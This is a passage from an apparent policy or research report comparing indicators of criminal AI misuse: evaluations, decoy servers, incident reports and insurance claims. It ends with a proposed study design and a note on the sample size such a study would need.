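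### Other indicators and the missing data

Each of the alternatives measures a different part of the path from a model's release to a victim's loss.

| Indicator | What it is best for | When information arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluations | What the best models can do | Around a model's release | Few tests include active defenders |
| Decoy servers | Numbers of indiscriminate attacks | Within hours or days | Most attempts fail, and targeted attacks avoid them |
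| Incident reports | Methods that work on real victims | Weeks or months later | Failed attacks and unnoticed thefts are missing |
| Insurance claims | The cost of attacks | After a loss | Insurers may not know whether an agent was involved |

Decoys give the fastest signal once an attack has begun. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fixes came out, but its decoys couldn't be broken into, so they measured attackers' interest but not their success. GreyNoise's vulnerable decoys measured both, which makes them more useful for tracking attackers' reliability. Insurance claims cover only insured victims and can't give an early warning, but they could show whether losses rose along with attacks.

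Evaluations are a better early sign of frontier capability than criminal use, and tests such as METR's are a better measure of reliability on long tasks because they count failures as well as successes. Neither can predict how many people will misuse a model. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes two methods that come closer. AISI analyses anonymised usage data for signs of misuse, and it asks experts to play criminals to see how much a model helps them.

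To find out whether criminal use adds anything to these indicators, researchers would need to choose a list of abilities in advance and track each one. They would record when a model first passed a test of the ability, when an open-weight model first did the same, when companies began to use it, and when criminals first tried it and first succeeded. They would also need to record when each of these facts became public, and to keep abilities that criminals never took up in the data. They could then check whether adding criminal use to evaluation results improved predictions of adoption or harm.

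Four rows in a table are far too few to show whether criminals tend to move before companies. If they did so 80% of the time, researchers would need about 16 independent cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the pattern from a coin toss. AI developers hold some of the most useful records, because they can see failed attempts as well as successful ones, but these records leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model privately.
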